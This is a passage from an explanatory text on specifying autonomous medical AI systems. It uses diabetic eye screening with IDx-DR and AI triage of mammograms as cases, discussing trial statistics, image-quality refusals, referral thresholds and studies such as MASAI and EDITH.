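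IDx-DR brings diabetic eye screening to the primary care clinics that patients with diabetes already visit. A staff member photographs the retinas, and software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as *LumineticsCore* and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

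### Requirements that came from the clinic

Most of the requirements follow from the fact that a primary care clinic has no eye specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, set them out and report how they tested them:

| Situation in the clinic | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can interpret a retinal photograph | A final result with no expert review | Comparison with specialist graders |
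| The photographer can't tell whether a picture is good enough | Feedback on image quality within seconds | Share of patients who get a result |
| Existing staff run the system | Four hours of training are enough | Operators who had never photographed an eye |
| The patient is about to go home | A result during the visit | Software returns it within seconds |
| Patients of every background attend | Consistent accuracy across age, race and ethnicity | Statistical comparison of groups |

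The level of disease that the system must detect comes from a treatment guideline. Specialists grade retinopathy on a numerical scale called ETDRS. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends a yearly check for people with no or mild disease (levels 10 to 20) and evaluation by a specialist for anything worse. IDx-DR therefore has to flag "more than mild" disease, which means level 35 or higher in either eye, or macular edema (swelling at the centre of the retina). Patients who meet this threshold need different care, so it has a clearer basis in the task than most of SMIRK's thresholds did.

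The FDA limited the intended use to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to pictures from one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

### Two algorithms and a refusal procedure

IDx-DR needs two photographs of each eye, one showing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one showing the macula, which provides central vision. The first algorithm checks whether the right part of the retina is in view, and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If a photograph fails either check, the algorithm indicates whether the operator needs to fix the camera's aim or the picture quality.

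Only adequate photographs reach the second algorithm. It has separate detectors for the signs that doctors look for, such as haemorrhages, fatty deposits and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels). Its developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a result of "detected" or "not detected". Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design reduces the risk of racial bias, because the same signs indicate retinopathy in patients of every race.

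When the photographs are inadequate, the operator follows a fixed procedure:

1. Retake and resubmit them, up to three attempts in all.
2. If the third attempt fails, give eye drops that widen the pupils, and wait until both pupils are at least 5 mm across or 30 minutes have passed.
3. Make up to three more attempts.
4. If these fail too, the system returns "insufficient quality".

If a patient gets no result, the clinic should either retest them immediately or refer them to an eye-care provider, according to the label instructions in the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The label also carries a warning that a patient who gets no result even with widened pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract.

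The first algorithm filters images before they reach the classifier, much like the filter that Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues recommend for unusual inputs. But the system never abstains on the grounds that the diagnosis is uncertain, so a patient with four sharp photographs and borderline disease always gets a definite answer. Some breast-screening systems pass borderline cases to a person.

### What the trial established

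The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. After clinic staff had used IDx-DR, a certified photographer took pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina and a scan measuring its thickness. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs without seeing the system's results, and the majority grade was used. IDx, which developed the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. An outside contractor therefore locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

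Of the 198 people with more than mild disease, the system flagged 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. Of the 621 without it, the system cleared 556, a specificity of 89.5%. Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. After statistical adjustment, the headline sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). The headline specificity, adjusted to correct for this recruitment, was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

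To judge whether these numbers were good enough, the trial tested two hypotheses of the form

$$H_0: p < p_0 \quad\text{against}\quad H_A: p \ge p_0,$$

where *p* is the true sensitivity or specificity. The value of *p*₀ was 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. Success meant rejecting both null hypotheses, each with at most a 2.5% chance of doing so wrongly. In practice, the lower end of each 95% interval had to lie above *p*₀, and both did.

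The trial's statisticians also used two higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, as the alternative hypotheses when they calculated the sample size. If the true sensitivity was 85%, 149 people with disease would give the trial at least an 85% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that sensitivity was only 75%. But Abràmoff and colleagues call the higher figures "superiority endpoints" and write that the system exceeded them, and the FDA's summary calls them performance thresholds.

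For specificity the difference doesn't matter, because the whole interval is above 82.5%. The estimate for sensitivity is above 85%, but its interval reaches down to 81.8%, so the trial didn't rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. Ruling that out would have required the system to find about 179 of the 198 patients instead of 173. Anyone writing a requirement of "at least 85% sensitivity" therefore has to state whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach 85%.

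Another 40 people had no grade from the reading centre. In a worst-case analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the centre would have contradicted the system on all 40. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7% (76.7% to 84.2%) and specificity to 89.8% (85.9% to 92.7%), so the trial would still have passed against the thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity.

Most of the 25 misses were of the least dangerous kind. The system caught everyone at level 43 or above and 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease, so 24 of the people it missed were at level 35 with no swelling visible in the photographs. The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings give more chances to find it. Repeating the test the same day would probably not help. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them every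 result the system gave was the same. A test a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see by then.

The system's sensitivity was 87%, whereas its near-identical predecessor had reached 97% on a laboratory data set. The difference is probably due mainly to a stricter reference standard, novice photographers and unselected patients. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Requiring the average human score, as Berry proposed, would have set a lower threshold than the trial's 75%.

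The choice of reference standard matters just as much for a newer version. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports a per-eye sensitivity of 97.3% against one of the Wisconsin centre's reference standards and 79.6% against another. A sensitivity requirement is therefore ambiguous unless it names its reference standard.

The evidence that accuracy is consistent across groups is weaker than the evidence for overall accuracy. The trial found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. But only 198 participants had the condition being tested for, which is a small number to divide into groups, and only 12 of the 819 participants with full results were Asian. If Black participants made up the same share of the 198 as of the whole sample, there were about 55 Black participants with the condition, enough to measure sensitivity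 only to within about nine percentage points.

Black participants made up 47% of the 73 people without a full result, but 28% of those with one. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of the two shares suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand trials. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to IDx-DR, because the 73 include the 40 people whom the reading centre did not grade. A requirement for equal performance should cover the share of people who get a result as well as accuracy among those who do.

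### Counting the people without a result

Of the 852 people whom the reading centre graded, 33 got no result from IDx-DR, so its coverage was 96.1%. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. The published sensitivity and specificity leave them all out, although each of them either saw a specialist afterwards or didn't. The trial's counts show how much this matters:

| What happens to the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
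|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 173/198 (87.4%) | 556/621 (89.5%) |
| Referred to a specialist | 183/208 (88.0%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |
| Sent home | 173/208 (83.2%) | 579/644 (89.9%) |

If the clinic follows the label, refusals slightly improve sensitivity at the cost of 23 unnecessary referrals. If it sends these people home, the estimate drops below 85%. (The FDA's summary gives the number of refusals as 33 in one place and 38 in another. With 38, specificity in the second row would be 85.7%.)

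Other studies often leave this information out. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) describes a pooled analysis of EyeArt, a competing system, that found 95% sensitivity and 81% specificity but inconsistent handling of unusable images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) compared IDx-DR with another product, RetCAD, using only patients whose images IDx-DR had already accepted, so it couldn't compare how the two handle poor images.

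### The FDA's conditions and later devices

IDx-DR was a new type of device, so the FDA wrote a set of "special controls" that also apply to later products of the same type. Developers must:

- analyse the hazards, and specify the camera and the image quality that the software needs;
- report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values (how often a positive or a negative result is right), with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use;
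- measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras;
- provide training, and test whether it works;
- define in advance which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness;
- state on the label what the device doesn't detect, and that patients need follow-up care.

These controls cover most parts of a capability specification, but they set no minimum sensitivity and no maximum share of refusals. Each developer must propose its own figures and persuade the FDA to accept them. IDx's plan for testing its operator training required novices to get four good photographs from at least 80% of patients, so a system could meet that target and still refuse one patient in five.

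Three autonomous systems for diabetic retinopathy now have US authorisation. EyeArt checks each eye for two levels of disease, more than mild and sight-threatening, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* (2026) reports that in its main trial of 942 patients, EyeArt had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 88% for more than mild disease, and gave 97% of patients a result. The third system, AEYE-DS, received clearance in 2024 for use with a handheld camera. The company's figures, as reported in Retinal Physician, are 92% to 93% sensitivity, 89% to 94% specificity, and a result for more than 99% of patients.

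### Refusals in working clinics

Google had already learned in Thailand how much trouble refusals can cause. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in its screening programme photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics where Google had added a system that gave an immediate result.

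The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, many of which nurses had taken in poorly lit rooms. Patients without a result had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which for some meant a long journey and lost work. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and the trips were unnecessary.

*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that a later Thai study of Google's system found a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, so the system's accuracy was not the problem. In Chow's rule, the cost of deferral *d* was high in these clinics. A strict quality filter that suits a hospital with an eye department next door may exclude too many people where the nearest specialist is hours away.

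*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. The hospital left out the eye drops that are part of the refusal procedure, and a third of the patients got no result. Staff couldn't get a full set of photographs from 133 patients, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 438.

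Among patients who got a result, sensitivity was 90.2%, close to the trial's figure, but specificity was lower than in the trial, at 83.0%. The published counts also show how screening would perform across all patients. If the hospital referred everyone without a result, it would catch 94.2% of patients with more than mild disease, but specificity would fall to 56.9%. If it sent them home, it would catch only 52.7%. Poschkamp and colleagues report a sensitivity of 52.7% and a specificity of 56.9% together because they count each missing result as an error. No hospital would see both figures at once, because it can't both refer a patient and send them home.

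Referring everyone without a result would bring the total to 900 referrals, 571 of them only because the system had given no answer. Specialists would still examine only about half as many people as if they saw everybody. Sending those without a result home would be dangerous, because they included 56 of the 134 people with severe retinopathy.

The American trial's figures suggested that this would happen. About 24% of the people who got a result needed eye drops first. Without drops, about 27% of the 852 participants would have had no result, and with only one attempt each, about 38%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) studied 875 of the Karlsburg hospital's patients, many of whom were probably also in the larger study. It allowed neither drops nor retakes after the software had rejected a set of images, and 37% of patients got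 no result. The close match is partly luck because the patients were different, but the 96% coverage clearly depends on the whole procedure and not just on the software.

Hunfeld and colleagues had reason to avoid the drops, because widening the pupils can set off acute glaucoma in some people. This is a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, and a screening site may have no eye doctor to treat it. They cite a study in which it happened to 2 of 6,760 people. Whoever writes the specification has to weigh that small risk against the many patients who would otherwise get no result.

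In their data, only 32% of people with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. The average age was 46 among those who got one and over 60 among those who didn't. Success also depended on who took the images. One nurse failed to get any image from 15.8% of patients, another from 3.3%. IDx-DR rejected 46.9% of a medical student's image sets on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months. The four hours of training may therefore be enough to start with, but an operator who rarely uses the camera probably needs a refresher.

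Refusal rates elsewhere vary widely. *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) found that AEYE-DS, used without drops in an endocrinology clinic, gave a result for 245 of 256 patients. The clinic had a newer camera and a novice operator. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists two American studies that used IDx-DR without drops. Every image was usable in the study at a children's diabetes centre, where the patients' age probably helped because pupils narrow with age. In the other study, 35% of images were unusable.

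A low refusal rate can also mean that a system accepts images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that an AI system in an Indian clinic accepted 99.5% of eyes, although human graders judged the images of 50 of the 686 eyes unusable. The system rejected only about 8% of those 50. It also found only 26.5% of the cases of macular edema. A specification that limits refusals therefore also needs to set a minimum share of unusable images that the system must reject. Otherwise, a developer could meet the limit by loosening the filter.

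RetCAD handles poor images in a third way, marking them as unreliable but still giving a severity score between 0 and 5. A clinic can choose the score at which it refers patients. With the manufacturer's settings, RetCAD would have missed 13 people with severe disease in Karlsburg. With a lower threshold set by Poschkamp and colleagues, it would have missed 2 and needed 766 referrals. IDx-DR would also have missed 2 if the hospital referred everyone without a result, but it would have needed 900 referrals. Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones.

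### From referral to examination

A referral protects a patient's sight only if the patient attends. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies that compared screening with and without AI. Attendance after referral was about 24 percentage points higher with AI, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. The studies differed greatly, and several clinics had also introduced reminders or help with appointments. The two largest gains came from clinics that had previously referred everyone with diabetes and now referred only those with a positive result.

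A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of giving patients their results sooner. AI determined which patients needed a referral in both groups, but one group received results immediately and the other after three to five days. Referral attendance was 51.5% with immediate results and 39.6% with delayed results. This supports the requirement for a result during the visit.

Many patients still don't attend their follow-up examination. At a New Orleans hospital that used LumineticsCore, 29.8% of patients with a positive result missed their scheduled eye appointment, according to Galindez, Wang and colleagues in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the study by Gil and colleagues, 34 of 76 patients with a positive result had the follow-up examination at the same institution, and four of those 34 needed treatment. Some of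 the other 42 may have gone elsewhere.

Suppose a clinic refers 88% of the people with disease and half of those referred attend. A specialist then sees 44% of the people with disease. Raising sensitivity to 95% would add 3.5 percentage points, while raising attendance to 60% would add almost 9. For such a clinic, reminders and help with booking are probably a better use of money than a more accurate algorithm.

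Patients whose images the system refuses to grade are the easiest to lose to follow-up, because they leave without a diagnosis. In their review of autonomous eye screening, *From Validation to Scalable Clinical Deployment*, Aqil, Weiner and Taranikanti (2026) found that unclear procedures for these patients were a recurrent failure. They recommend that clinics track refusals and completed referrals, and decide in advance what levels of each will prompt action.

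### Diseases outside the task

IDx-DR looks only for diabetic retinopathy, so a "not detected" result doesn't mean the eyes are healthy. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, which gradually destroys sight by damaging the optic nerve. The system flagged 5 of them for retinopathy and cleared the other 6. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of those 6 had glaucoma. The system also cleared 13 of the 26 people with possible signs of macular degeneration, another cause of blindness.

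Abràmoff and colleagues justify the narrow task on the grounds that finding diabetic retinopathy early is known to be effective and worth its cost, which is not yet known for glaucoma or macular degeneration. A system that checks only for retinopathy can still miss many patients who need a referral for other eye diseases. In *Eye and Systemic Disease Management Changes After Teleophthalmology Screening in Primary Care* (2025), specialists remotely reviewed images from 200 consecutive primary care patients and found 7 who needed a referral for diabetic retinopathy, 18 for macular degeneration and 26 for suspected glaucoma.

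The FDA responded with a label warning that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should see an eye-care provider for that. In its risk assessment, the agency also assumed that patients would keep seeing their eye specialists, who might catch some of the retinopathy that the software missed. But clinics buy the system because so many patients don't see one. A negative result may make a patient even less likely to book a full examination, so a specification for this task should include the exact words that staff use to explain that result, and a check that patients understand them.

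## Which mammograms the AI may decide alone

IDx-DR has to give a result for every case with usable photographs, because a primary care clinic has no specialist to pass the case to. Breast screening programmes already employ radiologists to read every image, so a specification for an AI system in screening has to state which images radiologists must still read.

In most European countries, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, a low-dose X-ray image of the breast. In the Netherlands, if they disagree about recalling the woman to hospital for more tests, one of them looks again and may bring in a third. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that the Dutch programme screened 874,391 women in 2024 and recalled 2.3% of them, about a third of whom had cancer. Each year, doctors diagnose about 2,200 more cancers in women who had a negative result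 in the previous two years, so screening misses roughly one cancer in four. Cancers that appear between screening rounds, called interval cancers, tend to be more dangerous than those that screening finds.

About 99% of the women have no cancer, so radiologists, who are in short supply, spend nearly all their reading time on healthy women. An AI system could save much of that time, but only if the programme can tell which images are safe to leave to it.

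### Low risk and high certainty

An AI system can estimate both the probability of cancer and how certain that estimate is, and either can help decide which mammograms a radiologist should read. Suppose a system examines each image five times, with random parts of its network switched off each time. For one woman it gives cancer probabilities of 3%, 3%, 4%, 3% and 2%, and for another 0%, 0%, 1%, 0% and 14%. Both average 3%, so a rule based on risk treats the two women alike. But the second woman's estimate depends heavily on which parts of the network are active, so a rule based on certainty could send her image to a radiologist.

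A third woman gets estimates between 96% and 98%. Her risk is very high, but her estimates are about as certain as the first woman's. A rule based on certainty could let the system recall her without human review.

Researchers have tried several ways of dividing the work. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies with about a million examinations, distinguish these among others:

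| Design | What the AI decides alone | What radiologists do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk allocation | Nothing | One or two read each image, depending on its score |
| Gatekeeper | Clears the lowest scores | Read everything else |
| Decision referral | Clears the lowest scores and recalls the highest | Read the middle |
| Second reader | Nothing | One reads every image, and others settle disagreements with the AI |

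In the studies that used the first three designs, the number of cancers found stayed about the same, and radiologists did 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. But only 2 of the 13 studies were prospective, and most of the others were simulations that ran an AI system on old images.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

One of the two prospective studies was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial of risk allocation. A commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the system's marks on suspicious areas. They had to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

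About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which explains why the number of readings fell by 44%.

The trial assigned 105,934 women at random to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists, and followed them for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

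| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The acceptance criterion was that the rate of interval cancers should be at most 20% higher with AI. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met the criterion. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

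The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers.

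Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Gommers cites a general estimate that these make up as much as 10% of screen-detected cancers. The additional cancers in MASAI were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Many of them were probably worth finding early, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many. Interval cancers were a good choice of main outcome for the trial, because a limit on them would not reward a system for finding harmless cancers, as a requirement for sensitivity alone would.

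A radiologist read every image in MASAI, and the AI's score only determined whether a second one would too. The system's coverage, meaning the share of cases it decided alone, was therefore zero. The trial provides strong evidence for dropping the second reading of low-scoring images, but not for dropping both readings, because the first radiologist may have found cancers that the score missed. The trial also can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of the marks on the images.

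### Letting the AI decide when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands examined a design in which the AI does decide some cases alone, in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025). RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America, describes how it works:

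1. The system looks for suspicious regions and gives the examination a score for the probability of cancer.
2. It also calculates how uncertain that score is.
3. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination, whatever the score.
4. Otherwise, the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled or cleared.

They applied this to 41,469 examinations from the Dutch programme from 2003 to 2018. They used half of the women to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them. The aim was to send as few examinations as possible to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than two radiologists had.

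They compared eight measures of uncertainty, as *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, explains. Some used repeated estimates like those in the example above, and others used only the probability itself. Three of the eight achieved the aim. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*, entropy is

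$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. The results on the test half were:

| | Hybrid | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 61.9% | 100% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.7 | 23.9 |

The AI could not have replaced radiologists altogether. It would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as the radiologists did, to find about as many cancers.

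The AI performed much better on the examinations it was certain about, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 on the uncertain ones. At the same specificity as the two radiologists, its sensitivity on the certain examinations was 85.4%, and theirs was 88.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but this group had only about 77 cancers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

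The cancer rate was 9.8 per 1,000 among the certain examinations and 8.6 per 1,000 among the uncertain ones, so certainty did not mean low risk. The uncertain examinations were harder to read and more often showed dense breasts, in which tumours are difficult to see. Verboom told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on them (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*).

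Of the cancers that the radiologists had found and the AI classified with certainty, the hybrid would have missed only one. It was an early cancer, still confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman, and the two radiologists had disagreed about it. The AI gave it a score of 30 out of 100 and an uncertainty of 0.57. The AI alone would also have missed two invasive cancers with scores of 40 and 44, but their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so the hybrid would have sent them to radiologists.

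### How much the certainty signal adds

Verboom's group also tried a rule based on risk alone, in which radiologists read only the examinations with the highest scores. To match the radiologists' results, they had to read 91.1% of examinations, compared with 61.9% under the certainty rule. There are two reasons to doubt that certainty itself explains this large difference.

First, the chosen measure, entropy, is calculated from the average probability, so it has the same value, 0.19, for the two women whose estimates both average 3%. It mainly separates extreme probabilities from middling ones, much as the two thresholds did in the tuberculosis example.

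Second, the risk rule allowed the AI only to clear women, while the certainty rule also allowed it to recall them. In a simulation on old images, only a system that can recall women can find cancers that the radiologists missed, and so make up for those it wrongly clears. A fairer comparison would be with decision referral, which uses two thresholds on the risk score. In a Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues, included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, decision referral found 6.81 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 6.91 for two radiologists, and recalled 2.06% of women instead of 2.53%. Verboom's study therefore shows that letting the AI decide at both extremes can work, but not that a separate measure of certainty is better than two well-chosen thresholds on risk. Learned rules such as CoDoC go further and use data on radiologists' own decisions to set the range that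 radiologists should read.

The entropy threshold also depends on how the system scales its probabilities. An examination with an uncertainty of 0.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 13%, counted as certain. Most examinations were above the threshold, so their most suspicious region must have had an average probability of more than 13%, although fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. If the probabilities were recalibrated to match the true risk, nearly all would be close to zero, and nearly every examination would count as certain. A hospital that recalibrates or replaces its system therefore has to set the threshold again.

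### Why the AI should only clear women

Under the hybrid that Verboom's group tested, the AI would have made 19% of all recalls without a radiologist. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025) reports that the group would prefer to let the AI decide alone only when its score is low and its certainty is high, with radiologists reading all other mammograms. This would limit the AI to cases where it is accurate, and Verboom thinks women may find this approach more acceptable.

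The restriction would add little work for radiologists. The AI's own recalls amounted to about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, so reading them would raise radiologists' share of the work only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. The main risk is that radiologists would dismiss some cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and a study of old images can't show how often that would happen.

The preferred design would do less to address women's concerns. Ridley reports in *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?* that over 75% of the more than 900 Dutch women in an earlier survey disapproved of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Under the preferred design, more than a third of women would still get a result that no radiologist had checked. Legal duties of human oversight may also rule this out in some places.

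The study is also limited to images from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The uncertainty measure covers only how the system classifies suspicious regions, so it gives no warning if the system doesn't detect a tumour at all. The study also didn't measure reading time. Because the AI handles the easier images, removing 38% of examinations from radiologists' workload will probably save less than 38% of their time. The researchers are planning a prospective study.

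### Setting a rule-out threshold

If an AI system may clear women on its own, someone has to choose the risk score below which it does so. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how a hospital can work out the consequences of that choice from its own records. They used 114,229 mammograms from an American hospital system, 864 of which came from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. An open-source model called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the records included whether the radiologist had recalled the woman.

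The simplest measure of harm is the number of cancers among the women the AI clears. But this overstates the harm, because the radiologist had missed some of those cancers too, so Bernstein and colleagues subtract them. They then make a further adjustment for the examinations that radiologists still read. With fewer images to read and a higher share of cancers among them, radiologists may find some cancers that they would otherwise have missed. The table shows the results for two thresholds:

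| | Clear scores up to 0.20 | Clear scores up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the AI clears | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| False alarms avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |
| Cancers among the cleared examinations | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologist had also missed | 82 | 19 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologist had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Cancers the radiologist had missed among the remaining examinations | 66 | 129 |
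| Extra missed cancers if radiologists now find 30% of those | 121 | −9 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. At 0.20, it is 141 − 0.3 × 66 = 121. At 0.05, it is 30 − 0.3 × 129 ≈ −9, or about 9 fewer missed cancers than before, which Bernstein and colleagues round to no change.

The threshold of 0.20 comes from a common statistical rule that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This rule implies a judgement about harms, because it gives missing 1% of cancers the same weight as reading 1% of the healthy images unnecessarily. Since there were 131 healthy images for every cancer, one missed cancer counts as no worse than 131 unnecessary readings, or about two hours of a radiologist's time at a minute per reading. Few hospitals would accept this if someone stated it openly, which supports Van Calster and colleagues' advice to start by weighing harms.

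The threshold of 0.05 seems much safer, but the claim that it causes no extra missed cancers depends on the 30% figure, which Bernstein and colleagues chose only as an illustration. Radiologists would have to find at least 23% of the 129 cancers they had missed to make up for the 30 that the AI would wrongly clear. They may not find that many. Gommers cites studies in which experts reviewed the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers and judged that radiologists had missed a visible cancer in only 14% to 35% of cases. Many of the others left no visible sign, so extra attention would not have found them. At a threshold of 0.20, even finding all 66 missed cancers would not make up for the 141 that the AI would wrongly clear.

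The number of false alarms avoided is also uncertain. The conditions that might help radiologists find more cancers might also lead them to recall more healthy women. At the 0.05 threshold, a 36% rise in false alarms among the remaining examinations would cancel out the benefit.

It helps to compare the two thresholds step by step, as with the curve of error against coverage. If the AI cleared the first 41,127 examinations, it would miss 30 cancers that radiologists had caught, or one per 1,371 examinations. If it also cleared the next 44,093, it would miss another 111, or one per 397. A hospital might reasonably let the AI clear the first group but not the second.

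A hospital could use an acceptance criterion like MASAI's to set the harm it will tolerate, then derive the threshold from that limit. MASAI's 20% margin allowed about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. If radiologists find none of the cancers they had previously missed, the 0.05 threshold would add 0.26 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations, which is within the margin. The 0.20 threshold would add 1.23, more than three times the margin. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different countries and lengths of follow-up.

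The result would apply only to one model and one population. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation by Moshina and colleagues that used a commercial system and three-dimensional images. In that simulation, the system cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. With Mirai, clearing 75% of examinations would have missed 20% of the cancers that radiologists had caught. The study designs differ, but a gap this large suggests that a better model could safely clear many more women.

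### Prospective tests and the EDITH trial

Simulations can't show how radiologists will behave once an AI system has removed the easy cases. ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study of 55,581 women, came closer to testing AI-only reading. Two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. The researchers calculated that the AI alone would have found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for the two radiologists, and recalled 1.55% of women instead of 2.93%.

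These figures are impressive, but the AI did not clear any woman on its own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations with a high AI score also went to a consensus conference, so the people who discussed them there probably helped keep the recall rate low.

The United Kingdom is running a much larger trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 sites. The £10 million trial is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Women who attend routine screening take part unless they opt out.

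EDITH tests the AI as a second reader, so that most images need only one specialist (Faisal, 2026, *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*). This may save less work than it seems to, because Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing one of the two radiologists can simply move effort to settling disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist. The trial should therefore count those discussions as part of the workload. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

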